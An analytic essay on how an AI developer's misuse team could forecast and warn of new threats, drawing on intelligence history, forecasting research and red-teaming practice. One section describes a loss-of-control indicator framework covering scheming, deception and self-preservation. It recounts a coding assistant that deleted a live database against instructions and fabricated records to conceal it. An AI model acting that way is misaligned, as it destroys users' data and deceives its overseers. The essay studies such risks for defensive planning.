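In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as a dollar, if an event happens. A price of 60 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a 60% probability. American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network, where only government analysts could trade. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner compared it with ordinary intelligence reports and concluded that the market was more accurate. Its probabilities were, on average, 11 percentage points closer to what happened.

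The comparison required turning written reports into percentages, so five analysts who had not worked on the reports read them and estimated the probability each one implied. These analysts also gave their own forecasts, once before reading and once at the end. Mandel reanalysed the data and published the average Brier scores.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
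| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Reports, as the readers interpreted them | 0.252 |
| Reports, updated by the readers for later news | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts at the end | 0.150 |

Mandel objects that the readers probably couldn't put aside the opinions they had just written down. Their own forecasts and their interpretations of the reports had a correlation of 0.52. The study may therefore have compared the market with five people rather than with the reports. Those five, working alone, matched the market, so its accuracy is hard to attribute to the wisdom of crowds. The traders also chose which questions to answer and when, and they got clear feedback, which report writers usually don't.

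A well-informed reader and a well-informed report should agree anyway, so the correlation alone doesn't settle the question. But the readers who were better forecasters also made the reports look more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98, which is stronger evidence even with only five readers.

Whoever is right, professional analysts read finished reports carefully, and the forecasts they inferred from them were less accurate than their own guesses. The reports may have been wrong, or unclear about how likely the writers thought each event was. A misuse team can at least avoid the second problem by putting numerical probabilities, such as "40%", in its warnings.

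### Where AI forecasters stand

An AI developer can get cheap forecasts from its own models, and by late 2026 the best AI systems predicted events about as well as the best human forecasters.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. In the individual rankings, humans took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the top ten bots, so it helps to choose good forecasters before averaging them.

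ForecastBench, a separate test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

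Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same caveat.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a problem that matters more for misuse. A system can score well on ForecastBench by staying close to the crowd's forecast. About half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 2026, human or AI, none had demonstrably beaten that price. But there is no market price to follow for a question such as whether scammers will adopt a method that only one company has seen.

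AI systems have also been weaker on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that experts think they still trail the top superforecasters. A product head deciding whether to pay for a fix faces a conditional question, because they need to know how far the misuse will spread if the old model is left as it is.

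Forecasters of both kinds keep underestimating how fast AI improves. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and AI then solved one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated how quickly models would improve on standard tests from 2021 to 2023. New misuse often depends on new AI abilities, so a forecaster who expects slow progress will probably expect the misuse later than it comes.

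No published test seems to score AI forecasters on misuse questions. The nearest thing is probably *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play various experts and estimate how much AI would help attackers. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible ones. This check is useful, but it doesn't compare the estimates with what attackers later did.

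*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) prints the instructions for a similar system, which tell the model that it has been overconfident in the past. That could make it underconfident, as one-sided training can do to human analysts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also reports that different models give inconsistent answers and that simulated experts favour well-documented situations. A new kind of misuse will have little or no documentation.

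### The question nobody asked

All these methods start with a question that somebody has already written. For example, a Facebook analyst in October 2020 might have forecast foreign interference in the election with perfect calibration and still missed "Stop the Steal" because nobody had written a question about it.

Even when somebody asks the right question, good forecasting habits can fail on an unusual event. On 1 September 2011 the tournament's organizers asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained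 people working alone. A single question proves little, and events with a 20% chance do happen. Still, training people to trust base rates can make their forecasts worse when the past is a poor guide.

Very rare events provide almost no evidence for judging forecasters. The Foreign Office researcher who denied every war would have had an excellent Brier score in most years. If an analyst answers twenty questions a year about disasters that each have a 1% chance of happening, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens. In such a year, someone who answered 0% to everything would score better than someone who gave the correct 1%. Even over centuries, their average Brier scores would be 0.0200 and 0.0198 respectively, where lower is better.

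Biological misuse is an extreme case of this problem. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Even twenty years without such an epidemic would do little to show which estimate was better, because the chance of that happening is 94% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and 74% if it is 1.5%.

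The forecasters also predicted when models would gain these abilities, and that prediction could soon be checked. They said 2030 at the earliest, but *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports research indicating that models already had some of them. Developers can often score forecasts of the steps that would come before a disaster, even when they can't score a forecast of the disaster itself. Experiments can also test forecasts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of a randomised trial that tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work.

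### Three questions a misuse team could score

A small team can run its own tournament. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two among trainee public health specialists in England, one with nine questions and one with eight, all about events up to three months ahead. The team's analysts could also keep their current methods. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend using forecasting alongside structured techniques.

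A misuse team could ask these questions each quarter:

| Question | What settles it | What the answer helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three unconnected actors try this new method by the end of the quarter? | A search for imitators, by someone who made no forecast | Whether to change the classifier or only ban the accounts |
| Will this pattern reach 500 accounts before the planned fix goes live? | Account records | Whether to hurry the fix or restrict a feature meanwhile |
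| Will anyone outside the company report a kind of misuse that isn't in our log? | The log as it stood on the first day of the quarter | How much time investigators should spend searching without a specific target |

The question about outside reports lets a team forecast surprises without knowing what they will be. If outsiders reported an unlisted kind of misuse in five of the last eight quarters, a sensible forecast for the next quarter starts at around 60%. That forecast gives a manager a reason to pay people to look for kinds of misuse the team is missing.

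The wording of the forecast questions has to allow for the team's own actions. Suppose an analyst says there is a 90% chance that a scam will spread, the company believes it, and a quick fix kills the scam. The analyst gets a poor score, 1.62, even though the warning worked. This is why the questions in the table cover attempts, which banning one group doesn't prevent, and growth before the fix goes live. The team also has to search for imitators, because if it never looks, it will find none and reward whoever answered 0%.

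Three questions a quarter would produce 12 results a year. Judging by the spread of scores in the prediction market study, the team would need about 90 scored forecasts to have even a 50% chance of telling a gap as large as the one between the market and the reports from luck. At 12 a year, that would take more than seven years. The team can speed this up by asking about imitators and account numbers for every new pattern it logs. Ten patterns a quarter would bring the total to 84 results a year, though two answers about the same pattern aren't fully independent evidence.

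The team probably doesn't need to hire superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions about threats such as AI and pandemics. AI assistance may help more. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from a fairly old AI model made forecasters 24% to 28% more accurate.

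The developer could also have its own model answer every question separately, and record those answers before the analysts see them. This would cost very little, and within a year or two the developer would have a test of how well AI models forecast misuse, which nobody seems to have published.

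## Which methods help analysts think of threats nobody has listed?

A team may be able to forecast that outsiders will soon report a kind of misuse it hasn't listed, but that forecast doesn't show what the misuse will be. Intelligence services have several techniques for producing ideas and provoking disagreement. Some have better evidence than ACH does, but researchers have mostly measured how many ideas people have or how confident they feel. They have rarely checked whether the threats people imagined later appeared.

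Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, one of the broadest evaluations, assessed 12 structured techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. Coulthart found moderate to strong evidence for brainstorming, devil's advocacy and ACH. In 2023 a psychologist reviewed research on the same three and found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but not for ACH. Most of the experiments that count against ACH appeared after Coulthart's review, which probably explains the disagreement.

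Getting analysts to use any technique is a separate problem. When Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at an American intelligence agency, one in three had never used the techniques. Analysts were more likely to use them if they had been trained in them or thought them valuable, but time pressure was not significantly linked to use. That is a little surprising, because many people told Artner and colleagues that the techniques were too slow.

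### Brainstorming

In a traditional brainstorming session, people sit together, call out whatever occurs to them and save their criticism for later. Five people who brainstorm this way usually think of fewer ideas than five people who work alone, then pool their lists and remove the duplicates.

Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) found that people produce fewer ideas in groups than alone mainly because they have to take turns speaking. They put people in separate rooms to speak their ideas aloud, and in some groups a light stopped each person from speaking while another member was talking. People who had to wait for the light produced only about half as many ideas as people who could speak at any time, whether or not they could hear the others. In meetings, too, only one person can talk at a time, and the rest forget their ideas or decide they aren't worth mentioning while they wait.

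Coulthart also concluded from the review that working face to face makes people less creative. Coulthart's own experiment pointed the same way. It had only 21 participants, all graduate students of intelligence studies, but much larger experiments have had the same result.

Seeing other people's ideas can still help analysts think of more, as long as nobody has to stop and listen. Paul Paulus and Huei-Chuan Yang (2000) had groups write ideas on slips of paper and pass them round, and these groups produced more ideas than the same number of people writing alone. A misuse team could copy this by giving everyone fifteen minutes to write privately, circulating the lists, and allowing another fifteen minutes for additions. A narrow question also helps, because "How might someone make money dishonestly with the new voice feature?" is much easier to answer than "What are we missing?"

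The private lists also let the team estimate roughly how many threats it has missed, by the method biologists use to count fish. If two investigators each list 20 threats and eight appear on both lists, there are probably at least 50 in all, so 18 or more are on neither list. Colleagues with similar training tend to think of the same obvious threats, so a fifth cyber specialist will probably add less to the exercise than someone from customer support.

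### Imagining that the plan has already failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed badly and each member writes down why. The members then read out their reasons in turn and revise the plan. A misuse team might imagine that it is next June and a newspaper has just revealed that criminals spent six months abusing a feature the company launched in December. Each member would write down what the criminals were doing and why nobody at the company noticed. The second question prompts people to look for failures in delivering warnings and making decisions, as well as for new crimes.

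In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington counted the reasons people gave for an event and recorded what kind they were. Articles about premortems often claim, usually citing this experiment, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. The experiment didn't measure that, because there was no list of correct reasons to compare people's answers with.

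In a more direct test, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method, such as listing arguments for and against the plan. The premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan the most. That was an improvement only if they had been overconfident, which the experiment couldn't establish because nobody carried out the plan. People who have just designed a safeguard probably trust it too much. But intelligence analysts tend to be underconfident in their forecasts, so a team shouldn't use a premortem to adjust its probabilities.

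### Devil's advocates and people who really disagree

A devil's advocate's job is to build the best case against the prevailing view. Colleagues may not take that case seriously, because they know the advocate is playing a part.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) compared devil's advocacy with real disagreement. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to make a business decision. In some groups all three members already preferred the same option, while in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The groups then chose what further information to read, and the experimenters counted how often they picked material that supported the option they already favoured. Having a member who really disagreed reduced the bias towards supporting material more than devil's advocacy did. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found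 that groups also thought of more and better solutions when the dissenter seemed sincere than when someone played devil's advocate.

This experiment is closer to misuse work than most, because misuse investigators also have to decide which records to read next. Before a discussion, analysts can each write down privately what they think is happening. If someone disagrees with the others, that person should argue for their own view. If nobody disagrees, appointing someone to argue against the shared view is a reasonable substitute.

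Coulthart's review likewise found that conflict tends to improve analysis, although the experiment with 21 students did not confirm it.

Organisations have to protect real dissenters, because people who contradict their superiors and recognised experts face strong pressure to conform. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo argues that in probably every warning failure somebody was right but never got an adequate hearing, and that the minority was right more often than not. This is a good reason to listen to minority views, but Grabo was writing only about failures, so the claim exaggerates how often those views are right.

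*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how American intelligence tried to make devil's advocacy permanent after failing to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted the consensus to be challenged automatically, and according to an early memo, "Everyone wants a challenge mechanism." Colby's staff then interviewed the managers who would have to work with one.

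The managers were much less keen. Some said that role-playing pushes an advocate into ever more extreme positions. One asked what a policymaker could do, other than worry, about a contrary view that the analysts themselves had no reason to believe. The staff noted that managers generally preferred the versions least likely to have any effect.

In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal under which senior officials would appoint a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if they were wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it, but the test is sensible and a misuse team could use it. A decision to relax the safeguards on biology would warrant a devil's advocate, but appointing one for every spam case would waste time.

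### What Israel's devil's advocate did in September 2023

After 1973, Israel created a permanent devil's advocate unit inside military intelligence. According to Pascovich's *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*, such a unit is meant to raise doubts among both analysts and decision-makers.

The unit had been right before. In 2006 a missile fired by Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, hit an Israeli warship whose anti-missile system was off. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, naval intelligence had denied that Hezbollah had such missiles, while the devil's advocate had used existing reports to argue that it did.

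The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the head of the unit warned four times in one week in 2023 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. The officer circulated notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment on the 26th, and repeated the argument the next day in front of the head of military intelligence. The notes reportedly went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. Hamas attacked ten days after the last warning.

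The officer argued that Hamas had reasons to disrupt both Israel's move towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the signs of recovery in the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival. This argument was correct, and it contradicted the army's belief that Hamas wanted quiet. But the reported warnings didn't give a date, place or method, or mention the "Jericho Wall" plan, so someone who accepted the argument might still have expected rockets, as the army did.

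This account comes from a letter, obtained by Israel's Channel 12, that the officer wrote in December 2023, after the attack. People tend to remember their own warnings as clearer than they were. Still, the officer cited dated notes with many recipients, and is unlikely to have invented something so easy to check.

If the letter is accurate, the unit understood the threat and delivered its warning, but the army kept its old assessment. The reported account doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that an objection from a devil's advocate tells a general very little if the advocate objects to most assessments. Suppose 5% of the army's assessments are wrong, and the advocate objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 80% of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that an assessment is wrong from 5% to only 5.6%, so a busy general can reasonably ignore it. If an ordinary analyst instead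 objects to 30% of the wrong assessments and 3% of the right ones, they miss most of the errors, but their objection raises the chance of an error to 34%.

Four warnings on one subject in a week were presumably unusual, but to know that, the recipients would have needed a record of how often the unit had pressed a point that hard and how often it had been right. An advocate in a misuse team could state a probability with each objection, so that colleagues can tell whether the advocate is objecting because the role requires it or thinks the threat is real.

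*Intelligence Supervision* (2024), a review by the Israeli research institute INSS of a book on the unit, describes other difficulties. The unit's job is to unsettle people, which damages its relations with the analysts it depends on. It is tiny compared with the organisation it checks. Analysts also often state their arguments too vaguely for anyone to challenge them. According to the book, the unit was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it, so it depends heavily on the goodwill of the boss whose thinking it is meant to correct.

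The paper also argues for judging the unit by whether it encourages competing interpretations, not by whether its assessments come true. That standard seems too generous, because a unit could meet it every year without preventing a single surprise.

### Red teams

A red team plays the opponent. In cyber security, its members attack their own organisation with permission, while in intelligence they may describe what the enemy is probably thinking. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the director of central intelligence ordered the creation of a Red Cell to write unconventional memos. According to Marchio, the memos were meant to provoke thought and were not presented as authoritative.

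Red teams that can run tests have a big advantage over a devil's advocate, because they can demonstrate that a misuse is possible instead of having to argue for it. Anthropic's testers, for example, found that a model operating a computer could help spammers. But a successful test doesn't show that real criminals will attempt the misuse. Testers also have to think of a misuse before they can test it, and engineers may not think like professional scammers.

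No good experiment seems to have tested whether red teams make warnings more accurate, so most of the evidence is historical. In 1976 American intelligence set up teams of outsiders to compete with its own analysts in assessing Soviet forces. According to Marchio, the teams working on missile accuracy and air defences were constructive. Another team, assigned the much broader subject of Soviet objectives, wrote a long polemic against the analysts, and somebody soon leaked it. A misuse team would do better to ask its red team whether a particular safeguard can stop a particular kind of fraud than to ask whether the company takes fraud seriously.

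Red teams also tend to disappear. The US Army promoted them during its campaigns against insurgents, when it needed to understand unfamiliar enemies. In September 2025 it removed the designated red team posts from its divisions, as Garri Hendell wrote in The Forge, an Australian military publication, in August 2026. Hendell blames the army's return to preparing for large conventional battles, and adds that thinking through an enemy's mindset is hard while lobbying for a bigger force is easy. This is one critic's opinion, and some units may still do the work informally. It does fit Betts's prediction that reforms decay when no disaster has happened recently. (Hendell also mentions the ancient Persian practice of debating a question once drunk and once sober, which no AI developer has yet disclosed trying.)

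### Turning an imagined threat into a list of indicators

Once somebody has imagined a threat, other people need to know what to look for. American intelligence agencies began listing indicators in the late 1940s, during the first crises of the Cold War. An indicator is something an enemy might do before attacking. If an analyst sees the enemy do it, Grabo calls that an indication. An indication suggests an attack but doesn't prove one.

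Analysts start by working out what the opponent has to do. An army that plans to attack must supply its troops, move them or at least alert them, and issue an order. They add details from the opponent's known methods and from what it did in recent crises. They then choose the steps that somebody could observe, and tell particular people to watch for them. Someone in the field needs to know what to look for and where, so a general list is of little use.

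Suppose a misuse team imagines criminals using a model to run fake charities after natural disasters. A short list might look like this:

| What the criminals must do | What someone could observe | Who looks | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a charity | New accounts write appeals for an organisation that isn't on any charity register | Fraud investigators | A local group hasn't registered yet |
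| Act while the disaster is in the news | Appeals for different disasters reuse the same wording | Whoever clusters disaster-related conversations | Real charities use templates |
| Reach donors | The same appeal circulates under several charities' names | A contact at a social media company | Several charities are running a joint campaign |
| Collect money | Donors complain to their banks | A contact at a payment company | An honest charity is badly run |
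| Deal with doubts | Accounts ask for replies to donors who want to know where the money went | Fraud investigators | Ordinary correspondence |

Every item has an innocent explanation, so someone needs to review the whole list together. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the groups writing disaster appeals is fake, and that each indicator is five times as common among the fakes as among the others. One indicator raises the chance of a fake to 0.5%, two raise it to 2.4%, and four raise it to 38%. With the invented costs used earlier, two indicators would justify an investigation and four would justify a ban. (The true chance is lower if one clumsy but honest organisation tends to produce several of them.)

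Not seeing an indicator is evidence only if somebody looked for it. If the team has no contact at a payment company, it should record the bank complaints indicator as "unknown", not "no".

The indicators may not appear in a neat order. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May. An analyst who treated mobilisation as a sign of attack within days would have raised the alarm three months early, and might have lost credibility by the time the invasion came. Even in a major crisis, analysts usually see only a small fraction of the indicators on a long list, so waiting for most of them would take too long.

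Writing the list may be the most useful part of the exercise, because specialists have to explain to each other how an attack would work. On a misuse team, the payments specialist may discover that the person who runs the classifiers has never heard of a step every fraudster has to take.

### A recent framework for AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has applied this method to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. They developed the list through discussions with AI companies and researchers, interviews with experts, and two simulated crises.

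They also define six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 1, researchers have seen the behaviour only in experiments or controlled tests. At Level 2, there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. By Level 5, attempts to correct the system no longer work.

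A misuse team could borrow the idea of tying each level to the source of the evidence. Level 1 might mean that only the red team has managed the misuse, Level 2 that one real actor has tried it, and Level 3 that several unconnected actors have. Everyone could then see what evidence would raise the level, and the company could agree in advance what to do at each one.

The framework's levels are hard to apply, though, as one of its examples shows. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also count it as deception, self-preservation and scheming, and their conditions for Level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable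 harm. The summary of the levels doesn't specify whether a case must meet every condition or just one, so one careful person could put the event at Level 2 and another at Level 4.

One problem is that the indicators overlap. A system that schemes will usually deceive someone, so one act can easily count toward two or three indicators. Grabo's indicators are narrower. Troops leaving their barracks and railways carrying ammunition are separate facts, and an analyst can record either without a theory about what the enemy wants.

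The framework also draws its indicators from trends that researchers and companies had already noticed, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have appeared in experiments or real use. It is therefore a good way to track known problems but is less likely to help analysts anticipate new ones.

### What a list leaves out

Any indicator list has a similar weakness. People who use one may watch less carefully for threats that aren't on it, as Facebook seems to have done in 2020. A list may therefore be worse than no list if a team treats the absence of listed indicators as proof that there is no threat.

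Adding more indicators to a list helps less than it might seem to, because each crisis tends to include something that no list anticipated, and a list of 300 indicators will have many that nobody has time to check.

A better supplement is a chronology of oddities, in which analysts record anything strange by when it happened rather than when they heard about it. An entry doesn't have to fit a theory. Suppose a team learns in June that a bank saw unusual refunds in March, and in July that a group of accounts changed its habits, also in March. If the team files these facts by report date, they end up weeks apart in different folders. In the chronology they are next to each other, and someone may ask what happened in March. Most oddities will mean nothing, so the entries should be short.

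A developer can test its lists against the misuse it later finds, which the experiments on brainstorming and premortems did not do. It would keep dated copies of each list. Whenever the team confirmed a new misuse pattern, somebody who hadn't written the list would check whether the pattern was on the version from three months earlier. An entry would count only if an investigator could have acted on it, because "new kinds of fraud" would match almost anything. If eight of the last ten patterns were on the list, the team is good at imagining threats and should put more effort into watching for them. If only one or two were, longer brainstorming sessions probably won't help, and the team should rely more on clustering and on leads from outsiders.

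## How should a developer organise its warning work?

A developer can assign warning to dedicated staff or make it part of every investigator's work. American intelligence had a dedicated warning officer for 33 years and then abolished the post. Specialists still disagree about whether that was a mistake.

### The National Intelligence Officer for Warning

Ikani notes that from 1978 to 2011 the US government had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who was supposed to warn leaders explicitly about developments of major concern. For most of that time the officer advised the director of central intelligence, who ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies.

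In the early 1980s the job was mainly to improve the warning system. In *Situation Report on Warning*, McManis (1983) describes setting up training, seminars and a conference for the heads of operations centres while in the post. The alert memorandum, the official form for a warning, had a bad reputation and had fallen into disuse. Analysts spent their days sorting incoming data and reporting what had just happened, and kept their more daring ideas to themselves for fear of being wrong.

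In July 1990 the warning officer, Charles Allen, concluded a week in advance that Iraq would invade Kuwait. According to *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997), Allen thought Iraq had massed far more troops than it needed to seize a disputed oil field. The president's advisers preferred the assurances of Arab leaders, who thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing. A dedicated officer can therefore understand a threat, warn the right people and still not persuade them. Mitzel doesn't report how many of the office's other warnings were wrong, so it's hard to know how much weight the advisers should have given this one.

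Two years later, the Director of Central Intelligence strengthened the procedure in a memo, *Warning* (1992), which aimed to avoid large numbers of false alarms while ensuring that nobody could brush warnings aside. A warning report had to reach the heads of the agencies fast, for example within an hour or two of completion. Each agency then had to reply in writing by the Warning Officer's deadline. The officer sent the replies and a summary to the director, who decided whether to pass the warning to policymakers or commission a full estimate. If the agencies' joint view seemed incomplete or misleading, the officer could add a personal assessment. A senior official had to review the system every six months.

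This design is thorough, and a misuse team could copy much of it. But the memo shows only what the director ordered, not whether the agencies replied on time or whether their replies improved anyone's decisions.

The reason the post ended is less clear. James Clapper, who became director of national intelligence in 2010, reviewed his office and cut functions that were neither required by law nor core missions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*. His published statement doesn't mention the Warning Officer, though the timing fits. He also put one officer in charge of the agencies' work on each region and subject, according to CIA's *Change and Continuity*. Those managers may have made a separate warning officer look redundant, but none of them is responsible for a threat that falls outside the existing subjects.

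Staffs that look ahead seem easy to cut. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, one of Clapper's successors as director of national intelligence, moved to abolish another, the Strategic Futures Group. Her office, ODNI, accused the group of injecting partisan priorities into intelligence. Whatever the merits of that charge, a small staff that often tells powerful people things they don't want to hear will have few defenders when budgets shrink.

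### Should warning be everyone's job?

The alternative to a dedicated staff is to treat every analyst as a warning analyst. The CIA had adopted this doctrine well before the Warning Officer's post ended. Davis (2003), a CIA veteran, thought it true only "if intent rather than effect is the standard". When the agencies shrank in the 1990s, they seemed to cut long-range warning much more than work on current events. After 11 September 2001, they moved still more analysts to immediate threats.

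In their 2019 book *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, former intelligence analysts John Gentry and Joseph Gordon argue against leaving warning to ordinary analysts. According to Manosevitz's review, *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, they don't believe that ordinary analysts can do warning analysis or that their managers would support it. They want a small unit of senior analysts who can bypass the usual process of agreeing a text with every other office. Air University Press' review, also titled *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, reports that they think a hybrid system can work well. The two recommendations are compatible if the small unit works alongside ordinary analysts who also watch for threats.

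Manosevitz, an intelligence officer, objects that Gentry and Gordon ignore what could go wrong inside such a unit. Its members might come to think alike or pick the evidence that suits them, and nobody outside it would have to approve their text. Gentry and Gordon also dismiss scoring predictions, which would be one way to catch such problems.

Gentry and Gordon also claim that few people make good warning analysts. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, replies that nobody has shown how the talents a warning analyst needs differ from those any analyst needs. Grabo's list, for example, includes initiative, hard work and a willingness to risk being wrong, which are useful in any analyst. Proctor thinks warning analysts differ in how they approach a problem. Most analysts look for the most likely outcome, while a warning analyst asks what else is possible. Anyone might learn to do both,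 but an analyst who has just settled on an explanation will find it hard to challenge.

Even so, Proctor doubts that ordinary teams will do enough warning, because their customers want current news and their managers reward output. But a separate office gets into territorial disputes, and it needs access to executives and the authority to assign work to other teams, which it may never get. Proctor doesn't insist on any particular structure, but considers it essential that somebody's job is to keep the warning work going.

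The participants in this debate are more confident than their evidence justifies. Proctor relied on earlier writing and consultations with experts, while Gentry and Gordon relied on history and their own careers. All three have taught warning or worked in it, so they could be expected to think it needs specialists. None of them compared similar organisations that differed only in how they arranged their warning work.

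Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, OpenAI's letter about Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's job advertisements don't describe any test of how to organise warning work. The companies may have compared ways of organising it privately.

A developer should probably have a warning staff of two or three people and still expect every investigator to report oddities. Davis makes a good case for leaving most of the work with the ordinary teams, who have the expertise, the data and the contacts. Davis also suggests that specialised offices could give analysts a temporary place to work away from the pressures of their own unit. Rotating one of the staff positions every few months would make the members less likely to think alike. This recommendation rests on case history, but the size of the staff rests on reasoning alone. Betts would add that no reorganisation will eliminate surprise, so the developer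 should keep the change small enough to reverse.

### Divide teams by type of harm, or join them?

Anthropic's 2026 report sorts misuse into seven areas, and a developer might naturally give each area its own investigators. Someone who has spent three years on romance scams will spot one faster than a generalist. But every team can miss misuse that crosses areas or fits none of them, much as the CIA and the FBI failed to combine what they knew about the hijackers of 2001. Facebook had a milder version of this problem when staff couldn't add up a group's offences across two separate designations.

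Seven teams form 21 pairs, and it's unrealistic to expect every pair to keep in touch. A shared warning staff needs only seven contacts. It can keep one log of bans and oddities for the whole company. It can also meet a member of each team once a week to ask what they saw and couldn't explain.

The main objection to sharing evidence widely is that more people can then read users' conversations. McManis describes a similar trade-off in intelligence agencies, where a warning that draws on the most sensitive sources can go to very few readers, and one for a wide audience has to leave out much of the evidence. A developer can reduce the privacy problem by putting short descriptions and account numbers in the shared log and leaving the conversations with the team that found them.

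Case history supports keeping the specialist teams and joining them through a shared log. An experiment adds some indirect support, since Brown and colleagues caught more simulated attacks when they pooled weak suspicions across accounts. But they pooled data automatically, whereas a shared log depends on persuading seven teams to fill it in.

### Reserve time for unexplained activity

Investigators who have a queue of alerts will work on those instead of an odd group of accounts that breaks no rule, because each alert has an owner and a deadline and counts towards somebody's metrics. In 1983, McManis blamed the same problem on better technology, because it brought in so much data.

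The developer can set aside some of this time from queue work. If ten investigators each reserve half a day a week, they will probably lose it whenever the queue grows. It would be safer to free one investigator from all alert review for a month at a time, then rotate to another. This takes slightly more time overall, because it uses a tenth of the team's time in busy weeks as well as quiet ones.

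This work does take time away from helping known victims, as managers may object. But the team loses less than a tenth of its results if it ranks its alerts by how suspicious they look and drops the lowest-ranked ones. In the earlier example, less than 1% of all the detector's alerts were real, and the share would be even lower among the lowest-ranked tenth.

Requiring investigators to make a fixed number of discoveries would be a mistake. Davis reports that one senior policymaker was indignant about officials who seemed to warn to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. An investigator who finds nothing in a month should be able to say so and list where they looked.

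Case history supports the claim that urgent work squeezes out warning. The remedy of monthly turns rests on reasoning alone.

### Give dissent a way past the line manager

McManis observed that when agencies have to agree on a text, they tend to suppress the alternative view, which may be the more alarming one. A line manager can also suppress an investigator's view without any bad intent, for example because they know the investigator's last three theories came to nothing and they have a queue to clear.

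Any investigator should be able to send a one-page warning straight to the warning staff. The line manager would get a copy and could add a comment, but couldn't stop it. The investigator would give a probability and say what evidence would change their mind. The staff would add their own probability and pass the warning on if either figure was above an agreed level. The investigator's figure should be enough on its own because a warning staff can suppress an unwelcome idea as easily as a manager can.

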